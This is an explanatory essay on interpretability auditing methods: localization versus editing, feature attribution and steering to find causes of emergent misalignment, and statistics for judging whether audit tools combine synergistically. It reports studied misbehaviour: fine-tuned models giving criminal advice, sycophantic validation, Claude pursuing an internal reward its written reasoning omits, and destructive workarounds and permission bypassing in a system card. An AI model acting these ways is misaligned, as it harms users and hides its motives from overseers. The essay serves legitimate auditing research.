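*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the best place to edit a fact a model has learned is where the model stores it. The researchers locate the fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that restores clean activations instead of inserting corrupted ones. They scramble part of the prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", and then restore activations from the normal run around one layer at a time. The more this brings back the answer "France", the more information about the fact those activations carry. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that inserting a corrupted activation tests whether a component is necessary for the answer, while restoring a clean one tests whether it is sufficient.

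The editing tool, ROME, changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Its developers had traced many facts, averaged the results, and settled on layer 6 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. But the results varied a lot between facts, and tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that researchers usually edit. If tracing is a good guide, editing each fact at the layer where tracing finds it should work better than always editing layer 6.

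Hase and colleagues edited 652 facts at nine layers and compared the results with the tracing effects for the same facts and layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were, if anything, slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

Tracing also had little room to improve the edits, because edits at layer 6 already averaged 99% on a scale where 100% is the largest possible increase in the probability of the new answer. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried other editing methods and harder problems, such as erasing facts or strengthening them. Across these tests, layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2 points. It helped most on a problem they had designed to resemble tracing, in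 which the edit has to make the model give the right answer to a scrambled prompt. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the tracing results to choose one.

### Why a plausible handoff can add nothing

Hase and colleagues suggest that the place that holds a fact need not be the best place to change it, because information builds up gradually across a model's layers and an edit at one layer may override what another contributes. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong about where facts are.

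An accurate first tool can even make results worse. Suppose edits succeed 99% of the time at layer 6 and 97% of the time at layers 13 and 17, regardless of which fact is edited. Suppose also that each of these layers stores a third of the facts, and that tracing always identifies the right layer. A researcher who edits the layer that tracing identifies succeeds 97.7% of the time on average, while one who always edits layer 6 succeeds 99% of the time. The handoff therefore has a value of −1.3 percentage points.

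A handoff helps only if the first tool can predict, case by case, where the second will do better than the default. Attribution patching can do this because it estimates the same quantity that activation patching measures. Arad and colleagues' output score is a brief trial of steering, so it can predict how a longer trial will go. Knowing which texts activate a feature, or where a fact is located, provides related information that can be correct but of no use to the second tool. When auditors have a choice, a rough version of the second tool's measurement is probably a safer guide than accurate information about something related.

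A worthless handoff is easy to miss because following it often works. Hase and colleagues list many studies in which researchers locate a behaviour in part of a model, edit that part, and treat the resulting change as evidence that they found the right place. This doesn't show whether editing elsewhere would have worked as well. ROME's success at layer 6 looked like good evidence for tracing, but comparing individual facts across layers weakened that evidence.

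Tracing had some value at an earlier stage, when it helped to show the role of early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject. ROME works better on average when it targets that token. A first tool may therefore be worth running once to set a default for thousands of cases, but not again for each case.

Later research suggests that better localization can still reduce the side effects of editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared several ways of choosing what to edit, including causal tracing and manual localization, in which researchers pick the components themselves. For edits to facts about athletes, only manual localization kept the damage to the model's other abilities small. This was its main advantage, and counting successful edits alone would not have revealed it. On the dataset that Hase and colleagues had used, scores on a general-knowledge test hardly differed between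 the methods.

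## Confirming an attribution finding by steering

After ranking features by attribution, an auditor can test the top ones by steering with them. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early example, in which researchers amplified a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model talked about the bridge. This supported their interpretation of the feature. An auditor who wants to know why a model gave a harmful answer has to confirm that the feature helped cause that answer, which is harder.

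### From a ranking to a test

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, look for the sparse autoencoder features that led a model to give a bad answer. They use the same gradient shortcut as attribution patching to estimate, for each of about 2 million features, how much less likely the bad answer would become if they reset that feature to its average level:

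$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss, which is higher when the answer is less likely. Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average, and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit the feature gains. Its attribution is 0.6, so resetting it to its average should raise the loss by about 0.6. A feature that changes the loss by 0.5 per unit still has an attribution of zero if it is at its average.

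A single answer's scores reflect everything about it, including its topic and language. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the bad behaviour and one without, and average the difference in scores across pairs. They keep the 100 features with the largest differences and steer with each one. They subtract the feature from the misbehaving model to see whether the behaviour becomes rarer, and add it to a separate, well-behaved model to see whether the behaviour appears. GPT-5 grades the new answers from both models.

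The new answers are important. If an auditor steered very gently and rescored the original answers, a push of size $c$ at one token would change the loss by about $c\,(g_t \cdot d_i)$. The attribution uses the same gradient, so agreement would show little more than that the auditor had computed the gradient correctly. A stronger push, with new answers and a grader, can fail to confirm the attribution even when the attribution is high.

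### Persona features

Earlier in 2025, OpenAI researchers used steering to test features they had ranked by a simpler method. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) studies models that learn one narrow bad habit and then misbehave in unrelated ways. For example, after fine-tuning on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

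Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and measured how active each feature was on 44 test prompts, before and after harmful fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose, which doesn't measure their effect on the answers. To test that effect, they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features at one fixed strength. They then tried the 40 that produced the most misalignment at 15 strengths each and kept ten.

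The strongest of the ten features, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model answer like a cartoon villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It ranked tenth, while the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, so a team that steered with only the top 30 features would have found just one of the ten. Strong features may also rank below 1,000th, where nobody tested steering.

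They also steered the original model with the toxic persona feature and measured how well it predicted the fine-tuning data, a check that used neither the 44 prompts nor the grader. Steering made the model better at predicting every set of incorrect advice and worse at predicting almost every set of correct advice. This helps explain why training on bad advice would strengthen the feature.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could detect it reliably, and a brief fine-tuning had changed little else in the model. They also repeated the ranking on examples from the fine-tuning data, as an auditor without the test prompts might. The four strongest features still ranked between 45th and 73rd, but two of the ten fell out of the top 1,000. Steering with the features would still require some way to measure the misbehaviour,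 and an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong may not have one.

The result has held up in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after similar fine-tuning. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

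### What the steered features have to beat

A rise in bad answers after steering along a feature is weak evidence that the feature causes them unless the auditor knows what steering along other directions does. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so feature directions overlap, and steering along one also affects others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a matched random control as mandatory for this reason. If 5% of random directions raise misalignment enough to meet the auditor's standard, testing 100 irrelevant features will yield about five apparent causes.

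The pushes also have to be of comparable strength. Wang and colleagues measure strength relative to the typical size of activations at the layer, so their first sweep, at 0.4, used pushes 40% as large as a typical activation. However, pushes of the same size can damage a model by different amounts, and a damaged model may look misaligned. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written data, it began to give garbled answers, some of which the grader counted as misaligned. Among models with less than 5% incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1%. They therefore used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of a model's answers were incoherent for their final steering results.

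Features ranked by activity alone are a tougher comparison than random ones. Including them tests the handoff by showing whether attribution chooses features better than a simpler rule does. Dupre la Tour and Mossing ran this comparison and also plotted the typical range of effects from random features. Their first model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and they computed attribution from 35 pairs of its answers. They used 148 pairs for their second model, which sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't.

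In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the models toward or away from the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activity did, and their average effect was larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing aren't surprised, since attribution, unlike a change in activity, estimates a feature's effect on the answer. They expect the gap to widen after broader training, which would change many features unrelated to the misbehaviour. Attribution also needs only the misbehaving model, while measuring a change in activity requires an earlier or well-behaved version for comparison.

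The same feature ranked first by attribution for both misalignment and undesirable validation. Adding it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature the researchers tested. They call it "provocative" because it makes the model write in an aggressive and extreme style. It may be a common cause of both problems, or it may make the model more extreme in general and so raise the rate of many behaviours that nobody measured. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by steering with the feature at the same strength and counting changes in unrelated behaviour, or by testing features that attribution had selected for some other behaviour.

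### What a positive result leaves open

If a feature passes these comparisons, pushing along its direction, at that strength and on those prompts, changes the behaviour more than similar pushes do. This is good evidence that the direction is related to the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the feature produced the behaviour in the unsteered model.

Steering can put a model into a state that it never reaches on its own. Wang and colleagues added their vectors at every token, but ordinary text may never activate a feature at every token. Steering only as far as the feature moves in normal use would make the test more realistic, although the effect might then be too small to measure. Wang and colleagues also found that no single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more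 factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did lead to factual errors.

Steering with a feature that makes a model misbehave may also make the model ruder, less accurate or more dramatic, and an auditor who grades only the misbehaviour won't notice these side effects. The cap on incoherence rules out the most obvious damage, but not fluent answers that have changed in other ways.

Steering a well-behaved model into bad behaviour also shows only that the feature is enough to cause that behaviour. Something else may have caused it in the misbehaving model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing draw a related distinction between gradients and attribution. A gradient identifies features that could push the model toward an answer, while attribution looks for features that were also active on the prompt and so may have pushed it there. A feature that would make any model lie can have a high gradient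 without contributing to a particular lie.

Subtracting the feature from the misbehaving model comes closer to showing that the behaviour depends on it. But a strong subtraction pushes the feature far below its normal level, which may itself cause the drop in bad answers. Resetting the feature to its average is a better test because it avoids that extra push, and an auditor could feasibly do this for a shortlist of 100 features.

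OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* shows how different the results of steering features up and down can be. This follow-up examined the features whose activity fell most during bad fine-tuning. Turning some of them up re-aligned the misaligned models, but turning many of the same features down misaligned the original model only to a limited extent. An auditor who ran only the first test might have concluded that losing one of these features was enough to cause the misalignment.

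### How far two results move a probability

Suppose an auditor thinks a feature has a 20% chance of contributing to a behaviour. How much a test result should change this estimate depends on the result's likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting the result if the feature contributes divided by the chance of getting it if the feature doesn't. If 80% of contributing features and 20% of other features have high attributions, a high attribution has a likelihood ratio of 4. If steering gives a positive result for 60% of contributing features and 10% of others, a positive result has a ratio of 6.

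To combine a result with a prior, the auditor converts the prior to odds and multiplies. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25, so the three possible conclusions are

$$0.25 \times 4 = 1, \qquad 0.25 \times 6 = 1.5, \qquad 0.25 \times 4 \times 6 = 6$$

which correspond to 50% after attribution alone, 60% after steering alone, and 86% after both. The last figure assumes that the tools make their errors independently. It's easier to see why this matters by counting features. Take 1,000 features, of which 200 contribute to the behaviour.

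| Feature passes (constructed numbers) | Relevant features, of 200 | Irrelevant features, of 800 | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Steering | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Both, independent errors | 96 | 16 | 86% |
| Both, shared errors | 96 | 64 | 60% |

In the third row, steering wrongly passes 10% of the 160 irrelevant features that passed attribution, the same rate as for irrelevant features in general. In the last row it wrongly passes 40% of them, because whatever causes a false positive in attribution often causes one in steering too. Steering still passes 80 irrelevant features in all, so it looks just as accurate when tested alone. But after a high attribution, its likelihood ratio is only 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. The two tools together then give odds of $0.25 \times 4 \times 1.5 = 1.5$, a probability of 60%, which is what the auditor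 would have gotten from steering alone.

Comparison with random directions can't reveal this problem. It helps to estimate the 10%, but it can't be used to estimate the 40%, because attribution didn't select the random directions. To estimate the 40%, an auditor would need features that attribution ranks highly but that don't matter. The auditor could find some by resetting each highly ranked feature to its average and keeping those whose resetting makes no difference.

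Attribution and steering can share errors in several ways. Both steps in the OpenAI work use feature directions from a sparse autoencoder, so if one direction mixes two concepts, both steps act on the mixture. The grader could also cause a shared error. If it scored extreme language as misaligned, both when sorting the original answers and when grading the steered ones, attribution would rank a feature for extreme language highly and steering would appear to confirm it. This possibility is a reason to check the provocative feature with a different grader, but it isn't evidence that anything went wrong.

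### Independence and the variety of evidence

Philosophers of science have asked more generally whether agreement between different instruments is better evidence than repeated results from one. *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) considers an instrument that is fully reliable with probability $r$ and otherwise a randomizer, which gives a positive report with probability $a$ whatever the truth is. Two instruments are independent if, once we know the truth, the report of one doesn't change what we expect from the other.

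In the simplest case, where the instrument tests the hypothesis directly, one positive report has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{r + (1-r)\,a}{(1-r)\,a}$$

When two independent instruments both report positive, this ratio is squared. If both reports come from the same instrument, $a^2$ replaces $a$, because a randomizer has to come up positive twice. With $r$ and $a$ both at one half, the ratio is 3 for a single report, 9 for two independent instruments, and 5 for one instrument used twice. A 20% prior then rises to 69% with two independent instruments and 56% with one instrument used twice.

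Independence doesn't always win. Bovens and Hartmann show that two instruments are better only when

$$2(1-a)(1-r) < 1$$

Suppose each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one reports at random, giving a positive result 10% of the time. Two positive reports from separate instruments have a likelihood ratio of about 12, but two from the same instrument have a ratio of 26. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports only 1% of the time, so the repetition is strong evidence that the instrument works, which makes both reports more believable.

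This exception probably won't help many auditors, because it depends on unreliable instruments giving random answers. A faulty attribution method tends to make the same mistake each time it is run on the same data. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) replaces the randomizers with systematically biased sources and finds that varied evidence is better again, although when independence comes in degrees, more of it still doesn't always strengthen confirmation. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that both models treat an unreliable instrument's reports as entirely irrelevant. That objection applies to attribution, since an estimate that is off by half can still rank a feature roughly correctly.

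Bovens and Hartmann also show that when one instrument tests several different predictions of a hypothesis, a further positive report can make the hypothesis less likely. This happens when the instrument was probably unreliable to begin with, an unreliable instrument would usually give positive reports anyway, and the predictions are weak. Similarly, if steering confirms all 100 features on a list, an auditor should start to suspect the steering test. One remedy they discuss is to calibrate the instrument on known cases. For example, a new method of dating artefacts can be tried on objects with the date carved into them. Steering could likewise be tried on models in which researchers already know which features matter.

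### When steering needs the attribution to aim it

The two results add in log-odds, so raising the probability to 86% isn't synergy in itself. Two auditors would also reach 86% if one computed a feature's attribution, the other steered with the same feature, and they compared notes afterwards. If auditors act only above an 80% threshold, the two results together are enough to act on, while neither is enough alone. This can look like more than addition, but that depends on the scale used.

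The case for synergy is stronger when nobody would have steered with that feature without the attribution. A random sample of 1,000 of Wang and colleagues' 2.1 million features would have a 1 in 2,100 chance of including the toxic persona, and steering with all of them would take 2,100 times as many runs as their first sweep. If the auditors in the example worked separately under such limits, the one using attribution would report a promising feature at 50%, and the one using steering would almost certainly report on features that don't matter. Sharing these results would leave the promising feature at 50%, and the auditors could raise that to 86% only by steering with the feature that attribution had picked.

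But attribution isn't the only way to choose what to steer. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature by ranking features by how much their activity changed, so the benefit of attribution is only its improvement over that ranking. Dupre la Tour and Mossing measured that improvement. Researchers can also steer without features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in their activations. Averaging the difference in activations between good and bad answers, much as Turner and colleagues do with pairs of prompts, could produce a steering vector without any ranking. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the sparse autoencoder than with simpler methods of this kind, so its main benefit here may have been saving time rather than making the discovery possible.

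Researchers can make a steering vector with a natural-language autoencoder, which puts a model's activations into words. They edit the description of an activation, use a second model to turn the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steer with the difference between the two, as the Transformer Circuits Thread explains. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on that work, describes a test in which Claude, given a certain system prompt, nearly always answered with an even number when a user asked for an odd one. Its written reasoning didn't mention rewards, but the description of its activations referred to a reward for even numbers.

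When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the resulting vector at a single token, Claude switched to odd numbers. The description gave them both a hypothesis and a way to test it. They could have built a similar vector from two prompts, one about rewards and one about penalties, but only if they already suspected that rewards were the reason.

### Readings without an intervention

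*Would This Change Your Answer?*, published in August 2026, examined how useful a reading is before anyone tests it. Karvonen and colleagues ran the study's prompt edits through an automated pipeline called CHIVE. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the output range of a short function called `randomNum` as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers, when the actual range was 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

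The pipeline turns such experiments into claims that a given edit would change a behaviour. A claim is true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. Another agent then estimates the probability that each claim is true. It always sees the conversation, and in some conditions it can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations.

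The table gives the chance that an agent rates a random true claim about Gemma above a random false one, measured over 1,294 claims. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predicting agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
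| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two tools clearly made Gemini's worse. Varying the number of tool calls and the amount of output didn't help Opus either. The agents did take the tools into account. With the natural-language autoencoder, for example, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%.

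Karvonen and colleagues examined this tool's output to find out why. The output usually described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but it contained a statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints of causation appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Alone, such a hint has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, enough to raise a 20% prior to 28%. Adding the hints to the agent's predictions improved the score by only 0.001, so the agent could already get most of this information from the conversation.

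Some plausible readings were wrong. When a user asked what kinds of goals Twitch streamers set, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default value in the instructions for an unrelated function, and when the investigator changed that default, the behaviour disappeared. The agent had concluded that Gemma chose a well-known name, because the tool's descriptions were about naming famous streamers, and xqc is one.

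Karvonen and colleagues barred steering and activation patching because an agent could use them to run something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result therefore applies only to reading tools used alone, and the three they tested did not include gradient-based attribution. They also describe the test as a proxy. Most of the behaviours were simple, and anyone who could sample from the model could check the answers directly. Auditors most need these tools when no such check exists. Some edits may also have effects that nobody could predict.

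They also tested whether the tools are needed to suggest hypotheses. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and a reading had traced this to faulty training data. They described only the behaviour to older models and asked for the five most likely causes. Claude Opus 4.1 put the faulty data first in 9 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 put it first in 3 and among its first three guesses in 6. The reading may have added less than it seemed to, although each model was guessing about a case that someone had already noticed and described.

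In their post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues advise researchers to verify causal claims by changing the model's prompt or activations, and to treat untested claims from these tools as suggestive. They acknowledge that it's often hard to design a change that isolates one cause. They also point out that claims about a model's beliefs can contain implicit causal claims. For example, a reading that suggests a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed it without that belief.

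### A system card with both steps

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports how the company tested the model, includes an analysis of the internal representations behind destructive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, reports that features for guilt and shame were active while the model used a problematic workaround involving files. An auditor with only this reading might guess that distress leads the model to break rules, or that guilt holds it back, since the features would be active in both cases.

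The steering results in that summary fit the second guess better. Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and vectors for negative emotions made them less common. This shows the direction of the effect, which the reading couldn't. It doesn't show that positive emotions caused any particular destructive action, and they might make the model readier to act in general. A further test could steer with the same vectors on harmless tasks and count how often the model went ahead without asking. That would help to separate a general readiness to act from a specific tendency to do damage.

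Anthropic also used a tool that describes activations in words. According to the summary, the tool may produce false descriptions, but Anthropic treated consistent mentions of a concept across many tokens as solid evidence. In Bovens and Hartmann's terms, these mentions are repeated reports from one instrument. They are persuasive if the tool's errors are random, because random errors would be unlikely to produce the same concept repeatedly. But if the tool tends to describe every tense situation as guilt, 20 mentions are little better evidence than one.

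## Testing whether joint use beats the pooled results

To test two tools for synergy, researchers can run the same investigator on the same targets under four conditions: with neither tool, with tool A, with tool B, and with both. "Neither" seldom means nothing at all. The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built can always chat with the target, for example, and it finds some behaviours that way. If $p_0$, $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_{AB}$ are the investigator's success rates in the four conditions, the interaction effect is

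$$I = (p_{AB} - p_B) - (p_A - p_0) = p_{AB} - p_A - p_B + p_0$$

This is what A adds when the investigator already has B, minus what A adds when the investigator doesn't have B. Swapping A and B gives the same number.

Epidemiologists use the formula to ask whether two causes of a disease do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives the example of smoking and asbestos. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone, and 4.50% with both, so the interaction effect $I$ is about +3 percentage points. A positive $I$ is not a reliable test of synergy between tools, because $I$ can be positive when joint use has gained nothing, and two tools can have synergy when $I$ is zero or negative.

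### The interaction effect of a pure union

In the earlier example with 20 targets, tool A finds 8, tool B finds 7, and 3 are on both lists, so pooling finds 12. Suppose that the investigator finds 2 targets with neither tool, and that both are among the 3 that A and B share. If an investigator with both tools finds exactly the 12 pooled targets, then

$$I = 60\% - 40\% - 35\% + 10\% = -5 \text{ points}$$

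Joint use has lost nothing here. The result is negative because the tools overlap. To see why, let $S_0$, $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the detection sets for neither tool, A and B, and let $n$ be the number of targets. In a pure union, joint use finds $S_A \cup S_B$, so

$$nI = |S_A \cup S_B| - |S_A| - |S_B| + |S_0| = |S_0| - |S_A \cap S_B|$$

If neither tool causes interference, the investigator still finds every target in $S_0$ with A alone and with B alone. $S_0$ then lies inside the overlap $S_A \cap S_B$, so it can't be larger than the overlap, and $I$ can't be positive. $I$ is zero only when the tools share no targets beyond those the investigator finds without them.

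The same algebra works for any joint result. If $U$ is the union baseline and $o$ is the share of targets in both detection sets, then

$$I = (p_{AB} - U) - (o - p_0)$$

The first bracket is the gain over pooling, and the second is the overlap that the tools themselves create. In the example, the second bracket is 5 points, so joint use must find one more target than the pool for $I$ to reach zero. A researcher who tested for $I > 0$ would miss that gain.

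Now suppose joint use finds 15 targets, 4 of them new, and misses 1 that was in the pool. The gain over pooling is 3 targets, or 15 points, and $I$ is +10 points. Neither number shows that a pooled target was missed. An auditor would want to know this, because also running A or B separately would recover that target and bring the total to 16.

Sometimes the four success rates are enough to prove synergy. VanderWeele and Knol explain that a positive $I$ shows that some people would get the disease only with both exposures, provided that neither exposure ever prevents the disease in anyone. The equivalent assumption for tools is that they never cause interference, which is hard to justify. Without it, the success rates have to pass a stricter test:

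$$p_{AB} - p_A - p_B > 0$$

The difference is then a lower bound on the share of cases that require both factors. The test works for tools because pooling two tools' results can never yield more finds than the sum of their separate totals. In the beekeeping example, with ten targets, joint use found 8 and each tool alone found 1, so at least 6 finds required both tools, and in fact exactly 6 did. In the example with 20 targets, joint use found 15 and the tools alone found 8 and 7, so the difference is zero and the test misses all four new finds. Passing the test is therefore strong evidence of synergy, but failing it is only weak evidence against synergy.

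### A positive interaction with nothing gained

The proof assumed that neither tool causes interference. Suppose that an agent finds 35.5% of behaviours with neither tool, 30.9% with A and 58.0% with B, which are rates that Sheshadri and colleagues measured for three versions of their agent. They did not test A and B together, so suppose that an agent with both finds 58.0%, the same as with B alone. Then

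$$I = 58.0 - 30.9 - 58.0 + 35.5 = +4.6 \text{ points}$$

No condition in this example scores higher than B alone, and the union baseline is at least 58.0%, so joint use can't have beaten pooling. The interaction is positive because A lowers the agent's score by 4.6 points when the agent doesn't have B and doesn't lower it when the agent does. Perhaps an agent with B ignores A. That would be useful to know, but the practical advice would be to leave A out.

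A researcher therefore has to calculate $I$ and also compare joint use with both the better single tool and the union baseline. They can do most of this by comparing the detection sets target by target, which shows which finds are new and which are missing.

### Estimating the union from averages

Many studies publish a success rate for each condition but no list of targets, so readers have to estimate the union. Toxicologists face a similar problem, because an insect killed by one poison can't show whether the other would have killed it too. According to *Assessing the Effect of Mycotoxin Combinations*, Bliss proposed in 1939 that if two toxins act independently and kill shares $E_1$ and $E_2$ of the animals, together they should kill $1 - (1-E_1)(1-E_2)$. This is also the formula for pooling two independent runs on a single target.

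Some insects die without any poison, just as some investigators succeed without either tool, and the simple formula counts these background cases twice. *Acute toxicity of the fungicide captan to honey bees* corrects for this by writing survival as a product. If $s_0$ is the share of untreated bees that survive, then $s_0 s_A$ survive pesticide A, $s_0 s_B$ survive pesticide B, and $s_0 s_A s_B$ should survive both. For audits, survival becomes failure. Dividing $1-p_A$ by $1-p_0$ gives the chance that A fails on a target that the investigator wouldn't have found anyway, and the predicted success rate for both tools is

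$$P_{\text{ind}} = 1 - \frac{(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}{1-p_0}$$

In the example with 20 targets, this independence baseline is $1 - (0.60 \times 0.65)/0.90$, or 56.7%, while the simple formula gives 61%. The true union is 60%. Someone who applied the corrected formula to the averages alone would find about three points of synergy in a pure union, because the formula implies an overlap of about 3.7 targets when the tools share only 3.

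Bliss allowed for this kind of error. As *Drug Combinations* explains, he included a correlation $r$ between an animal's susceptibility to one agent and its susceptibility to the other. If agent 1 is the stronger, the prediction is

$$E_1 + E_2(1-E_1)(1-r)$$

When $r$ is 0, this is the simple independence formula. When $r$ is 1, the weaker agent affects only animals that the stronger one would have killed, and the combination does no better than the stronger agent alone. For the two tools, ignoring background successes, the prediction therefore rises from 40% to 61% as $r$ falls from 1 to 0. Researchers can estimate $r$ from target-by-target results, but with those results they can calculate the union directly, without $r$.

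### Points, ratios and ceilings

Suppose an investigator succeeds on 10% of targets with neither tool, 20% with A, 30% with B, and 60% with both. The interaction effect is $60 - 20 - 30 + 10$, or +20 points. But A doubles the success rate whether or not the investigator has B, from 10% to 20% and from 30% to 60%, so on a ratio scale there is no interaction at all:

$$\frac{p_{AB}\,p_0}{p_A\,p_B} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.3} = 1$$

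The independence baseline for these rates is 38%, so joint use beats it by 22 points.

The choice of scale can reverse the answer. For smoking and asbestos, the additive interaction is positive, but the ratio is 0.78, so together they multiply the risk by less than the product of their separate effects. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of these scales. A claim that two tools "interact" is therefore almost uninformative without a scale.

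Percentage points are usually better for audits because they convert directly into a number of findings. Suppose that auditors can add A to only 100 audits. Adding it to audits without B should produce 10 more findings, and adding it to audits with B should produce 30 more. The ratio is the same in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer either. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument about a limited supply of a drug.

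Measuring $I$ in percentage points works badly when success rates are high. If the success rate is 20% with neither tool, 70% with A and 60% with B, adding the separate effects predicts 110%, so even perfect joint use would give an $I$ of −10 points. The independence baseline for the same rates is 85%, so joint use can still beat it.

The independence baseline has a trap of its own. *Not Only a Formulation*, a study of a fungus that kills insects, in effect predicts the death rate as

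$$P = 1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

which is correct if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the death rates that each ingredient would cause without any natural deaths. But the study describes taking both from total deaths on treated leaves, which include natural deaths. Doing this with 10%, 20% and 30% gives a prediction of 50% instead of 38%. The mistake makes synergy harder to show, so a positive finding would survive it, but real synergy could go unnoticed.

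### Compiler feedback and search in Lean

A study from another field shows how much researchers can learn from a complete set of conditions. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, gave an agent 400 theorems from mathematics textbooks and lecture notes to translate into Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics. The agent translated only the theorem statements and did not have to prove them. A translation succeeded if it compiled and two judge models both rated it faithful to the original.

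Zhang and colleagues tested the agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, with all eight combinations of three tools. Compiler feedback showed whether the agent's code was valid and what the errors were. A search tool looked up names and definitions in Lean's mathematical library, and a smaller model trained on Lean wrote first drafts.

| Share of 400 theorems translated faithfully | Without draft model | With draft model |
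|---|---|---|
| Neither feedback nor search | 19.75% | 24.50% |
| Search | 33.00% | 36.00% |
| Feedback | 61.25% | 58.75% |
| Feedback and search | 62.00% | 60.50% |
| Interaction of feedback and search | −12.5 points | −9.75 points |

Zhang and colleagues report the average of the two interactions, −11.1 points. (An appendix gives −11.6, and its breakdown by field of mathematics implies about −9.8.) Search added 12.4 points when the agent had no feedback and 1.2 points when it did. They interpret this as substitution.

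A negative interaction alone can't establish substitution, since any two tools that overlap will produce one. Without the draft model, the agent translated 245 theorems with feedback, 132 with search, and 248 with both. If the tools are substitutes, nearly all of the 132 should be among the 245. Pooling the two single-tool runs would match the joint total of 248 only if 129 of them were. If successes with the two tools were independent, the pooled total would be about 271. Pooling would then have beaten joint use by 23 theorems, which would indicate interference between the tools. The published totals don't show which theorems the two single-tool runs had in common.

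The agent's behaviour makes substitution the more likely explanation, meaning that it mostly replaced one way of getting information with another. Both tools draw on the same installed copy of Lean and its library, and a compiler error often reveals a missing name that the agent could otherwise have looked up. When Zhang and colleagues added search to feedback, the agent made 1,726 lookups and ran the compiler 1,050 times instead of 1,496, but it translated almost no more theorems. Search may still be worth having if lookups take less time or compute than compiler runs.

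The comparison is also uneven because the agent made a single attempt when it had no tools but could take up to 24 steps when it had them. A no-tool agent with 24 steps might have corrected some of its mistakes, and a higher $p_0$ would make the interaction less negative. The results with the draft model avoid this problem because all four conditions used the multi-step agent, so −9.75 is the fairer estimate.

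### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

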